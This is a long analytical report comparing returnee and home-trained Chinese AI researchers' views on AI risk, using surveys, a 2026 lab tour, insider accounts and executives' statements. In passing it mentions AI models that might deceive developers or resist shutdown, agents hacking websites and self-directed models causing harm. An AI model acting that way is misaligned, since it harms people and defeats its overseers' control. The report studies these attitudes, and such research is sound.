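*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large survey to include researchers in China. The survey received 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024 from people who had posted AI papers to an online archive. Of the 3,765 who named the country they worked in, 8 percent, or about 300 people, worked in China. That is many more than Zhang and colleagues could have reached.

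The paper gives no separate results for them. Among all respondents, 87 percent thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, about 3 percent mentioned existential risk and 4 percent the difficulty of aligning or controlling AI systems. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were all more common answers.

Even a separate breakdown for China would reveal little on that question. If researchers in China answered like everyone else, about ten of the 300 would have named existential risk, too few to compare returnees with home-trained researchers. The agree-or-disagree questions would be more useful. For instance, 51 percent of all respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and a comparison within China on that question could use hundreds of answers. It would also require knowing where respondents studied,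 but the paper reports only where they work.

The survey was available only in English and went to people who had published in English. Researchers who have lived abroad may be more willing to answer an English questionnaire, so returnees could be over-represented among the 300. Nobody appears to have published a newer survey of AI researchers in China, at least in English.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking

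Students at China's top universities are a main source of recruits for its AI labs. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) asked 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University for their opinions on several statements about AI. They reached the students through online forums open only to current students.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% | 12% |
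| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause for at least six months | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% | 14% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% | 19% |

These students were optimistic about AI and mostly unworried about extinction, though more than a third would have supported a pause. Many other Chinese people share their optimism. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites a survey in which 69 percent of Chinese people thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

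When Corvino and Li asked students about the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also put AI last in an earlier poll by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, so the ranking is weak evidence of a view particular to China. Existential risk placed higher when the students compared AI's risks with each other, receiving the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. These results are compatible, because a student can think that AI is unlikely to end humanity but that extinction would be one of the worst things it could cause.

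American students may be a fairer comparison than American adults. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement. If elite students are generally less alarmed than the public, comparing Tsinghua students with American adults will exaggerate the difference between the countries. However, the Harvard question doesn't match any in the Chinese survey, and someone could think governments should work on the problem without being personally worried.

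Tsinghua students reported more familiarity with AI than Peking University students did, but were less inclined to think that it would surpass human intelligence. Students who know about AI don't necessarily know about AI safety, and a technical education might make some of them more sceptical of large claims about AI. The difference could equally reflect what students at the two universities study.

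Corvino and Li also cite a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing of young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields in China. In that survey, 76 percent thought "strong AI", which covered both human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable, but most didn't expect it before 2050. People closer to the field may have taken advanced AI more seriously than students in general, or their survey may have asked about something different.

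The student survey is of limited use for predicting what lab staff think. It covered students of every subject, most of whom will never work on AI models. Nearly all were presumably home-trained when surveyed, and some will since have gone abroad. If Corvino and Li had also reported who planned to go abroad, their data could have served as a baseline for a study of returnees. The survey is also old for a fast-moving subject. Like the three large researcher surveys, it predates DeepSeek's release of R1.

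### Wording, translation and candour

How common concern about existential risk appears to be among researchers depends on the survey question. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues found that about 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry. These results are compatible, because a researcher who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction in the distant future may still worry more about fraud or unemployment next year.

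Critics say that questions about extinction encourage respondents to take the idea seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey by Grace and colleagues because he thought many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear an AI apocalypse. Framing greatly affects the general public's answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

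A question's wording would distort a comparison between returnees and home-trained researchers if the two groups reacted to it differently, but not if it inflated everyone's answers equally. A returnee from Berkeley might recognise the extinction question as one side's framing of a long-running argument and answer according to which side they favour, while a home-trained colleague might take it as an ordinary forecasting question.

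Some of the student questions are ambiguous too. Students who disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States might have thought that cooperation was essential, or that AI wouldn't be safe either way. The question about a threat to the human race asked how worried students were, but Corvino and Li describe the answers as agreement that such a threat is possible. Some of the 64 percent who "disagreed" may just not have been worried about it.

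Corvino and Li found no natural Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI", so they used a phrase meaning "frontier AI", which emphasizes how advanced the technology is rather than what it might do to society. A question about Chinese researchers' familiarity with AI safety would be even harder to translate, because *anquan*, the Chinese word for "safety", is so broad. A good Chinese questionnaire would avoid the word and ask about particular ideas, such as a model that deceives its developers or resists being shut down.

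Respondents may also hold back. The students gave their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the authorities could lead people to give acceptable answers. They consider the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States the most political, and the majority agreed with the government on both. But most Americans in the polls they cite also favour regulating AI, so the students' support for regulation needn't reflect fear. The students also chose surveillance and loss of privacy as AI's most worrying risk, which is some evidence that they answered candidly, since other answers would have been more likely to please the Chinese authorities. Lab employees might be more guarded than students, especially if they suspected that their managers would see the results.

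## Lab visits and insider accounts

Surveys have reached few of the people who build models at Chinese labs, but visitors have met some of them. In late April and early May 2026, a group of writers and researchers from the United States and Britain toured most of the leading labs. They met many young, home-trained researchers who followed American AI closely but had little to say about its long-term dangers. None of the visitors separated the remarks of foreign-trained and home-trained researchers, so the trip can't show whether returnees think differently. The visitors proposed several explanations for why the researchers said so little about these dangers, and each implies something different about returnees.

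### The tour and its hosts

Caithrin Rintoul of SAIL Media organised the nine-day tour of Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The group included Nathan Lambert, who trains language models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The newsletter writers Kevin Xu and Afra Wang also went, as did Alex Colville of the China Media Project and Matt White of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Wang was the only member of the group who had grown up in China.

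In his newsletter Interconnected, Xu estimated that the group spoke to researchers from about 85 percent of the leading labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance Seed and 01.AI. The members' lists of hosts include neither Tencent nor Shanghai AI Laboratory. Because the visitors missed Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety researchers, they may have underestimated how much Chinese labs care about safety.

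Some meetings took place in large conference rooms, others over pizza, at dinner or in hotel lobbies. Lambert told Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* (2026), that two to four communications or operations staff were in the room, and more at the biggest companies. Some researchers' managers also attended. He thought the companies let the group in because they were courting Western audiences.

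In *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* (China Chatbot, 2026), Colville quotes an anonymous source who told *The Beijing News* that the visit was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Colville also warns that the group generally met only a few people at each company, who may not have been typical.

The visitors' five or six accounts agree on most points, but they are closer to one observation than to six independent ones, because the visitors sat in many of the same meetings and then compared notes. Wang commented on a draft of Colville's article, and Lambert read a draft of Wang's.

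### Home-trained interns who read X

Many of the researchers the group met were interns, though the word is misleading. Xu describes doctoral students who spend one or two years at a lab, with the same access to data, computing power and internal systems as permanent staff. They are in their mid-twenties on average, and most come from Chinese universities and have not studied abroad. In *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert also reports that students made up a large proportion of the core contributors. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships. A Chinese lab could therefore have mostly returnees in senior posts and still depend on home-trained students for much of its research.

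Only one member of the tour, White (2026), compared the two groups directly. *Eight Days in China* describes most labs as a mix of English-speaking returnees with graduate degrees from the United States or Britain and mainly Chinese-speaking researchers from universities such as Tsinghua and Zhejiang. According to White, the returnees keep the lab in touch with researchers elsewhere by reading new papers, using social media and going to international conferences, while the home-trained researchers know more about infrastructure and making models run efficiently.

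This is hard to reconcile with Xu's home-trained interns, who are constantly on X and can discuss technical subjects in English fairly easily. White also reports that every researcher on the trip who discussed the matter read X daily. Perhaps everyone reads X, but returnees post and travel more. White may also have been thinking of older staff. A home-trained researcher at one of these labs still doesn't seem to need a returnee colleague to find out what people in California are saying.

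China's block on X does not seem to get in the way either. Nathan Labenz, a podcaster who made a separate two-week trip later in 2026, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that virtual private networks are illegal but universal, and that companies issue them to staff. Conferences may matter less than they once did. People at more than one lab told Xu that going to conferences for ideas had become a waste of time because papers take so long to appear.

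Someone can read X every day without reading much about safety. The researchers in these accounts talked mostly about new methods, benchmark scores and coding tools, above all Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which they accessed through workarounds. Wang (2026) mentions in *Mandate of AI* that people online were discussing the 245-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model they couldn't use. They wanted to work out how advanced the model was. Wang doesn't say that any of them worked at a lab. Still, anyone who read the card for that purpose would have come across Anthropic's safety tests.

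Colville gives the best example of safety ideas reaching a lab's daily work. A developer who trained one company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, said the main challenge was stopping them from hacking websites. The team had written its own safety framework and also drawn on the work of METR, an American organisation that tests what AI models can do by themselves. Technicians had been working on such problems for months before the internet regulator issued its guidance on agents, so they weren't simply following its instructions.

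Colville doesn't say where this developer studied, and it may not have mattered. The team needed to stop its agent from breaking into websites, and METR publishes its methods online in English. A home-trained engineer would have had as much reason to read them as a returnee.

### What they said about risk

Lambert found that far fewer researchers in China than in the United States had developed opinions about AI's economic effects or long-term social risks, or wanted to influence them. Language wasn't the main obstacle. He writes that even in long conversations, researchers who spoke English well responded to philosophical questions with confusion, as if he had asked the wrong person.

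When the group asked for definitions of AGI, several researchers at different labs said it would exist when AI could replace them. Xu heard curiosity and little worry in this answer. The definition seems to be common, since Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that labs across China define AGI as "smart enough to do human work". It doesn't rule out concern, because an AI that could do an AI researcher's job could presumably help build its own successor, and many accounts of losing control begin that way.

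Technicians at Moonshot were blunter and called AI safety research "overrated". They told the group they had little need to spend time on the dangers of superintelligence in their models because the company had so little computing power. One worried more about the job market than about existential risk. Colville found a milder version of this attitude at every lab. Researchers worked on the practical safety problems of current models and put off the rest.

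The Moonshot technicians knew enough about safety research to have a low opinion of it, which makes them a clear example of exposure without concern. Their views also make it harder to argue that company leaders with foreign experience pass on caution to their staff. Moonshot's co-founder and chief executive, Yang Zhilin, did research at Google Brain and Meta AI, and White thought the company's office felt more like a Silicon Valley start-up than a Chinese research institute. But this was one conversation with a few employees, and Yang's own views may be quite different.

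Members of the tour didn't always agree about what they had heard. Colville concluded that the companies weren't really concerned with AGI, while Lambert described Z.ai to Shao as "very AGI-pilled", meaning that people there believe in AGI and are working towards it. A screen in Z.ai's showroom put the company's progress towards AGI at 42 percent, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. White found none of the American anxiety about AI and jobs, but the technician Colville spoke to at Moonshot was worried about jobs. The visitors had so few conversations at each lab that one talkative engineer could easily change their impression of the whole company.

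The visitors found more interest in present-day harms. White reports that most major labs employ safety researchers who do real work, mainly on content moderation, legal compliance and misuse. Labenz looked at regulation and research institutions as well as companies, and found considerably more safety activity in China than Western observers usually assume. Visitors who mostly meet model-builders will miss much of it.

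The comparison with the United States may also be unfair. Xu contrasts Chinese engineers with Western researchers who debate AI's future on X and on podcasts and lobby lawmakers about it. Those are the most vocal people in the American industry, and their colleagues may be much less interested. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed mostly non-Chinese researchers, and few named existential risk as their main worry.

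### Why they had so little to say

Lambert first attributed the researchers' silence to humility. He wrote that they didn't want to comment on issues they weren't informed about and cared mainly about building the best model. On 7 May he corrected this, saying that humility could play a part but that he had given it too much weight. He pointed instead to the researchers' upbringing and education in a system that doesn't encourage debate about how society should change.

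A commenter on the Interconnects essay suggested a more specific cause, which is that Chinese universities offer much less general education than American ones, so scientists keep to their own fields and leave social and ethical questions to other experts. If so, a foreign bachelor's degree should make more difference than a foreign doctorate, which can be as narrow as a Chinese one.

Wang accepts Lambert's observation but thinks that explaining it by Chinese engineers' temperament is cultural essentialism. Wang thinks that under an unwritten social contract, the state decides what AI is for. The government and the academic institutions it funds are responsible for questions about lost jobs, inequality and human meaning, while companies build the technology. On this view, an engineer who kept quiet about those questions would be respecting a political boundary, whatever their personality.

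Xu's explanation is similar to Wang's but focuses on what one person can achieve. An American researcher who worries about AI can speak out, write to legislators or campaign for a policy. An ordinary researcher in China has no comparable outlet, so worrying looks like a waste of time. The researchers told the group that AI should not do bad things, and that their government could and should make sure it doesn't.

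The Moonshot technicians blamed a lack of chips, and the shortage is real. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* (2026), by another member of the group, cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. Xu writes that researchers at one lab dropped their jaws when the visitors told them roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher. Researchers at a lab so short of chips might reasonably expect superintelligence to appear elsewhere first. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because Colville saw the same tendency to deal with problems later at labs with significant computing power.

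The researchers may also have had opinions they chose not to share with foreigners. Wang thinks this is why so many of them gave the same modest answer about being replaced, although several of their companies' founders talk openly about building AGI. It was a safe reply in front of Westerners who might write down anything they said. Colville describes a similar moment with a well-respected Chinese policy expert, who told the group that safety researchers were concerned because ordinary individuals, not just companies, could now push the most advanced models forward. When Colville then asked whether open-source AI was a worry, the expert paused briefly and said no.

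Caution doesn't explain everything the visitors heard, however. An employee trying to impress American guests would be unlikely to tell them that safety research is overrated. One founder told Wang that companies have to buy Huawei's chips but that the founder's own company didn't use them, which seems much riskier to admit than a fear of superintelligence.

Age could also matter. White put the researchers' average age at around 25, and Lambert thought a lack of philosophical distractions helped students build good models. American doctoral students of the same age might have been just as uninterested.

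The explanations make different predictions about returnees:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Upbringing and education (Lambert) | Returnees have more to say about risk, especially those who went abroad young and stayed for years |
| A social contract with the state (Wang) | Returnees say and do much the same as colleagues at work, though their private views may differ |
| No outlet for individual concern (Xu) | Returnees arrive with more interest in the subject and gradually lose it, unless they are senior enough to advise officials |
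| Too little computing power (Moonshot technicians) | Training makes no difference within a lab, and labs with more chips show more concern |
| Caution in front of foreigners (Wang) | Returnees seem more open if they are used to talking to Westerners, or more guarded if their foreign ties could attract suspicion |
| Youth | Returnees seem more concerned only because they are older on average |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Wang's and Xu's fit the visitors' reports best, because they also explain why the researchers were confident that the government would take care of safety. If Wang and Xu are right, a lab that hired more returnees might have more people who privately worry about AI, but not necessarily more who say so or act on it.

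Lambert's corrected explanation gives foreign training the largest role. The visitors could have tested this by asking each researcher where they had studied, then comparing people of about the same age at the same lab. They would also have needed to allow for language. About 30 percent of the group spoke Mandarin, so many of the conversations were probably in English, which favours people who have lived abroad. Labenz admits to the same bias on his own trip. If researchers who could speak comfortably to foreigners still had few opinions about long-term risk, their Chinese-speaking colleagues may have had even fewer, or may have shared theirs only in Chinese.

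### Insiders' accounts

An employee of one of the labs replied to Lambert in the comments that tribalism between Chinese labs was real, and that Lambert may have missed it because people didn't want to show it to a visitor. If staff hid an ordinary business rivalry, they could have hidden their opinions about AI risk too.

The employee's second, more serious objection was that building superintelligence requires people who are mature enough to take responsibility for it and who can think about society, politics and morality as well as science. In practice, the employee said, these broader perspectives were often overwhelmed by "a pure engineering mindset and also by power". The comment is anonymous and doesn't indicate where its writer studied. But it comes from someone inside a lab who cares about these questions, and it suggests that others raise them and are overruled, which a survey of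 staff opinions wouldn't show.

Zhang Chi, a returnee, gives a more detailed account. He studied computer science at Zhejiang University, took a doctorate in AI at the University of California, Los Angeles, and moved back to Beijing in 2021. He joined ByteDance Seed in early 2025 and left after about a year for Peking University. In *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* (2026), he told Che that the atmosphere was fairly relaxed, with a two-hour midday nap break, but that everyone felt an unspoken pressure to do well on benchmarks. Managers concentrated on the tests they were responsible for, and a poor score could hurt a researcher's evaluation.

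Zhang worked on a team that taught models to prove mathematical theorems. After the models reached silver-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team had to do more to improve the company's main models, which he found less interesting. A researcher who joined such a team with worries about AI risk would probably have found little reward in pursuing those worries, whether they had trained in China or abroad. Zhang didn't feel government pressure over the direction of research, and saw ByteDance as essentially a commercial company trying to catch up. His account is compatible with the social contract Wang describes, which works without anyone giving orders.

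His career also shows that researchers may not act on a strong view they bring home. His doctoral supervisor in Los Angeles, Zhu Songchun, is a well-known critic of the idea that more data and computing power will lead to general AI. Zhu returned to China in about 2020, and Zhang followed. Zhang still partly agrees with Zhu, but he went to work on large language models because he considered scaling the only method that works across the field. A returnee who picked up safety concerns in California could make the same compromise.

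*Topology of "China AI"* (Wang, 2025) recounts a conversation with another engineer who had studied in California, known only as H. He leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies and argues on LessWrong, an online forum where people have debated the dangers of AI for years. H said China's AI scene suffers from "metaphysical poverty" because everyone is busy building and few stop to ask what the technology is. He added that Silicon Valley has too many philosopher kings.

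H's case is weaker evidence that studying abroad leads to exposure than it first appears, because of the order of events. He had spent a decade at major Chinese technology companies before he turned to open-source AI. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, apparently while he was living in China, he deleted Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and began to spend countless hours on LessWrong. He may have acquired his English and his taste for such arguments in California, but a home-trained colleague could have read the same site. H recalled that in 2022 and 2023 practitioners like him had not yet developed "today's 'AI doom anxiety'", which suggests that some Chinese engineers now worry more than the visitors' accounts imply.

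Neither Zhang nor H describes working at an American AI lab. Zhang compared ByteDance with Google only by repeating a rumour that Google could finish a round of training in three months while ByteDance needed about six. Someone who had worked at OpenAI or Google and then at Moonshot or ByteDance could explain how each company decides whether a model is safe to release, and what happens to an employee who objects. No returnee appears to have published such a comparison. They have good reasons not to, since their old employer may hold them to a confidentiality agreement and their new one may send communications staff to sit in on the interview.

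## Public statements by company leaders and staff, compared by training

Leaders of Chinese AI companies speak under their own names, so their statements can be matched to where they trained. These statements don't suggest that returnees worry more than home-trained leaders do. Chen Deli of DeepSeek and Peng Zhang of Z.ai, who both appear to be home-trained, have given or signed the most serious warnings. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yao Shunyu of Tencent, both returnees, have argued against letting fear slow AI down or have said little about severe harm. But the speaker's job and the occasion explain these differences at least as well as education does, and the group is far too small to show a general pattern.

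### Nine people, chosen by position

The table below starts from nine prominent people at seven companies, rather than from public statements about AI risk, because a search for statements would miss Chinese executives who have made none. The table also counts the absence of a statement as a finding.

| Person | Training | Most substantial statement on AI risk | Date and setting | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
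| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | Returnee | Fear must not stop work on AGI | January 2026, AGI-Next summit in Beijing | AGI in general |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | Returnee | Rejected predictions of imminent mass unemployment | June 2026, Tencent customer event | Jobs |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Home-trained | None found | Out of public view from February to November 2025 | None |
| Chen Deli, DeepSeek | Probably home-trained | AI may replace most jobs and become smarter than humans | November 2025, World Internet Conference | Jobs and social order, with a hint of loss of control |
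| Tang Jie, Z.ai | Home-trained | Signed a statement from an international safety dialogue | Invitation-only dialogue | Severe risk |
| Peng Zhang, Z.ai | Probably home-trained | Signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence | October 2025, open letter | Loss of control |
| Wu Yonghui, ByteDance | Returnee | Not examined | | |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | Returnee | Not examined | | |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Probably home-trained | Not examined | | |

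"Not examined" doesn't mean silent. Lee, for one, has written whole books about what AI will do to society.

Yao Shunyu and Yang Zhilin are the two returnees who matter most here. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (姚顺雨)* (2026) lists a first degree from Tsinghua's Yao Class, a doctorate from Princeton and a research job at OpenAI from June 2024 to September 2025. Another AI researcher's name is spelled the same in Latin letters, so someone searching in English can easily attribute one person's opinions to the other. Yang studied at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI*.

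The home-trained labels are less certain. Tang told the AGI-Next audience that he had graduated in 2006 and been at Tsinghua for about 20 years, but that could include a visiting year abroad. "Probably" in the table marks people whose full careers are unconfirmed. If Chen had a foreign degree, the table would lose its sharpest contrast.

### Warnings from DeepSeek and Z.ai

Liang met President Xi Jinping at a televised symposium in February 2025. Gizmodo's *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively* reports that nobody from DeepSeek addressed the public again until November. That month, the company sent Chen, a senior researcher, to speak at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The other five companies on stage sent their chief executives, according to TechCentral's *DeepSeek warns of social upheaval from AI* (2025).

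The moderator, Wang Jian, asked Chen an encouraging question about how openness could help AI benefit society. Chen answered mostly with dangers. In Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*, which calls him Victor Chen, he divides the next two decades into three periods and gives technology companies a different duty in each:

- **Three to five years:** People and AI enjoy a "honeymoon", because AI can't do many jobs alone but makes workers more productive. Companies should spread the technology cheaply.
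- **Five to ten years:** AI starts to replace some workers. Companies should warn the public which jobs and skills will lose their value first.
- **Ten to twenty years:** AI may replace most jobs and shake the social order. Companies should become "guardians of humanity" and, at a minimum, protect people's safety.

Chen also thought the Industrial Revolution was a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Its machines were tools that assisted human intelligence, and new jobs appeared as old ones vanished. AI, he said, could become an independent actor and surpass people, so there might be no new jobs for them. He didn't think anyone could stop this. He said some company would always push ahead, because the way to earn exceptional profits from AI is to capture the value of the labour it replaces.

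This forecast is severe, but it is mostly about work. Chen didn't describe a model that escapes its developers' control or helps someone build a weapon, and "protect human safety" could mean many things. Later in the session he said that AI needed to learn continuously and autonomously in realistic environments, as people do. He presented this as a way past AI's current limits, though many safety researchers would see it as making a system harder to control. He also said he was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about society.

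In October 2025, Peng Zhang formally endorsed a more drastic position by signing the Superintelligence Statement, an open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) checked for signatures at eight AI companies and found that Zhang was the only chief executive to sign. Six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI had also signed, but no corporate leader at those three companies had. Nobody at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed.

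Z.ai nevertheless kept building more capable models. Three months later its chief scientist, Tang, gave a keynote at AGI-Next, which the company hosted with Tsinghua. In the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang says that combining computers' strengths in calculation, programming and search might produce "superintelligence", perhaps exceeding humans in certain areas. He also says self-awareness in AI models is possible and worth exploring. The keynote alone suggests enthusiasm, but Tang is also among the signatories listed in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, which suggests worry.

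Chen and Zhang, both home-trained, also disagree with each other about what to do. Chen said AI development can't be slowed, while Zhang signed a letter asking governments and companies to stop an important part of it.

### Yang Zhilin on fear

Yang came closest to dismissing the case for caution. At AGI-Next he quoted a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, about why people should keep developing AGI. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the argument was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that people can't let fear stop progress.

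The remark shows that Yang knows people are afraid of AGI and thinks the fear needs an answer, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks a disaster is. Someone could put the risk at 10 percent and still believe the benefits justify it. The wording is also too indirect to support a close reading, because it is a translator's summary of Yang's account of a chatbot's reply.

A 2024 interview shows more clearly how Yang understands safety research. Asked about Anthropic's emphasis on explainability, meaning the ability to say why a model produced a particular output, Yang replied that explainability is about trust, and that a model that almost never makes things up doesn't need to be explainable. He said in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin* that more of the right data would solve that problem, because alignment improves with scale just as other abilities do.

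Many safety researchers would object that a model can be accurate about facts and still pursue something its developers don't want. They hope to look inside models partly to detect this. Yang had heard of the research and thought it was about reliability, a reasonable reading given that he was selling an assistant that searches long documents. In the same interview he said the next generation of AI should overcome the shortage of training data by improving itself, which he treated as an engineering problem.

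In March 2026, Yang gave a keynote at the opening of Beijing's Zhongguancun Forum, representing technology companies. 李 (2026) reports in *杨植麟:以底层创新重塑全球AI技术标准,输出智能时代中国方案* that his theme was how open-source AI can speed up the search for the upper limit of intelligence. He described building large models as turning more energy into intelligence. This is consistent with his January remark, in which he also presented the upper limit as worth reaching.

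### Yao Shunyu after OpenAI

Yao should be a good test of whether working at an American lab makes someone speak publicly about risk. He worked on two early agents, Operator and Deep Research, at OpenAI before becoming Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025 at age 28.

His public remarks since then have mostly concerned products, research culture and competition. In June 2026 he appeared at a conference for Tencent's cloud customers, where Dowson Tong, a senior executive, asked whether the company was too slow in AI. Yao said anxiety was spreading in Silicon Valley, where people expected AI to take every job within a year or two and wanted to make money quickly and retire. He said Tencent saw AI as a long-term game that had barely begun, and he compared the present to the 1970s, when the personal computer was new. These remarks come from a machine translation in Sinica Podcast's *In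 the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026).

Chen's and Yao's forecasts about jobs overlap, even though they sound like opposites. Chen expects a productive honeymoon of three to five years before AI replaces many workers, so he, like Yao, would reject the claim that everyone will be unemployed by 2028. The clearer difference is that Chen went on to discuss the next 20 years and Yao didn't. At AGI-Next, Yao had said that people who can use AI tools were replacing people who can't, and that China should teach more people to use them.

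Yao told Tong that his doctoral thesis had listed four directions for future research, including "safe and robust deployment", and that he felt lucky to be working on exactly those directions now. The phrase is too broad to indicate concern about loss of control, since it also covers ordinary errors such as an agent ordering the wrong meal. But its inclusion is a reason not to describe him as indifferent to safety.

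A simple word count would wrongly include some remarks that aren't about AI safety. Yao complained at AGI-Next that Chinese researchers "prefer to work on safer problems". He meant problems that someone else has already shown to be solvable, such as pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wanted people to take more risks in choosing what to study.

### Speakers on the same stage

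Two events offer a fairer comparison than separate interviews, because the speakers at each faced the same audience on the same day. At AGI-Next, the moderator asked Yao and Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, about models that teach themselves. Yao said that this was already happening, gradually rather than suddenly, and that Claude had written 95 percent of its own project's code. Lin, who appears to be home-trained, wanted models to decide for themselves what to do, but he worried that they might then do something harmful, such as throwing a bomb into a conference hall. He considered this a bigger risk than harmful content.

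Lin's answer in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) was closer to concern about loss of control than anything Chen said at Wuzhen. He compared training a model to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities, but he still considered self-directed learning a critical next step. Lin isn't in the table because he wasn't on the original list of nine, which was meant to prevent adding people after finding a good quotation.

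ChinaTalk's editors cut the same panel to about half the length of the Chinese transcript and left the passage out. A reader who relied on their version would have recorded Lin as silent on risk. Similar cuts could explain some of the silence attributed to Yao and Yang.

The Wuzhen panel included two entrepreneurs with American training. Han Bicheng left a doctorate at Harvard to build brain-computer interfaces, and Huang Xiaohuang took a doctorate at the University of Illinois and worked at Nvidia before returning to found a company that makes 3D design software. Han talked mostly about patients. Huang mentioned a "worrying trend" of AI reducing the number of creative office jobs, but his worry was partly commercial because his customers were people in those jobs. His company decided to charge for machines instead.

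Neither man gave a warning like Chen's about AI that surpasses humans. This is weak evidence about returnees, because Wang asked each speaker a different question and neither man's company builds chatbots. But Wang didn't ask Chen about danger either, and Chen still raised it.

### Role, investors and government

Liang and Chen have similar training and both work at DeepSeek, but Liang stayed out of view for most of 2025 while Chen gave a gloomy forecast on a national stage. Where they trained can't explain this difference. The company presumably decided who would speak. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, notes that DeepSeek skipped nearly all the major technology conferences that year. Liang's silence therefore looks like part of a general habit of saying little, and it doesn't show that he is unworried.

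A person's job explains more of the pattern. Yao runs the Hunyuan models and, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), is leading work to add AI agents to Tencent's products, including group chats on WeChat. An executive in that position has a commercial reason not to tell cloud customers that AI will wreck society. At Wuzhen, Chen had only DeepSeek's reputation to promote. Academics have even more freedom to speak about the risks. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the United Nations Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

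Investors should have a similar effect to customers, but Peng Zhang's case doesn't fit. He signed the call for a ban only a few months before Z.ai listed in Hong Kong, when a cautious chief executive would have avoided anything that questioned the company's purpose. He does speak to investors about other matters. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, the founder of an investment site interviews him about the company's business model and whether computing power, data or algorithms are holding AI back. Perhaps investors pay little attention to open letters. They may also have assumed, probably correctly, that no ban was coming.

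Ties to the government could make company figures more or less willing to speak about risk. Chen gave his warning at an official conference, so the authorities evidently tolerated it, even though Thorbecke says Beijing has spent years trying to suppress the topic Chen raised. Z.ai does much of its business with state customers, but its chief executive signed a letter organised by an American non-profit. These cases make it hard to argue that closeness to the government keeps company figures quiet about risk, though it might still affect how they talk about it. Chen asked companies to protect society and said nothing about whether officials were doing enough.

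At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi referred explicitly to "loss of control" of AI, which DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes as new. Chen, Zhang, Lin, Yang and Yao all made their statements before this. An executive who warns about loss of control now may just be repeating the president, so later statements will be a poorer guide to what people believe.

Companies also differ in policy even when their people have similar training. Home-trained people are prominent at both Z.ai and DeepSeek, but Z.ai returned the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey on AI companies' safety practices and DeepSeek didn't. An unanswered survey can't be taken as a sign of indifference, though, because Anthropic hadn't returned it either, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even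 as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI answered in 2025 but ignored the 2026 survey, as did DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

### Why nine people can't give a rate

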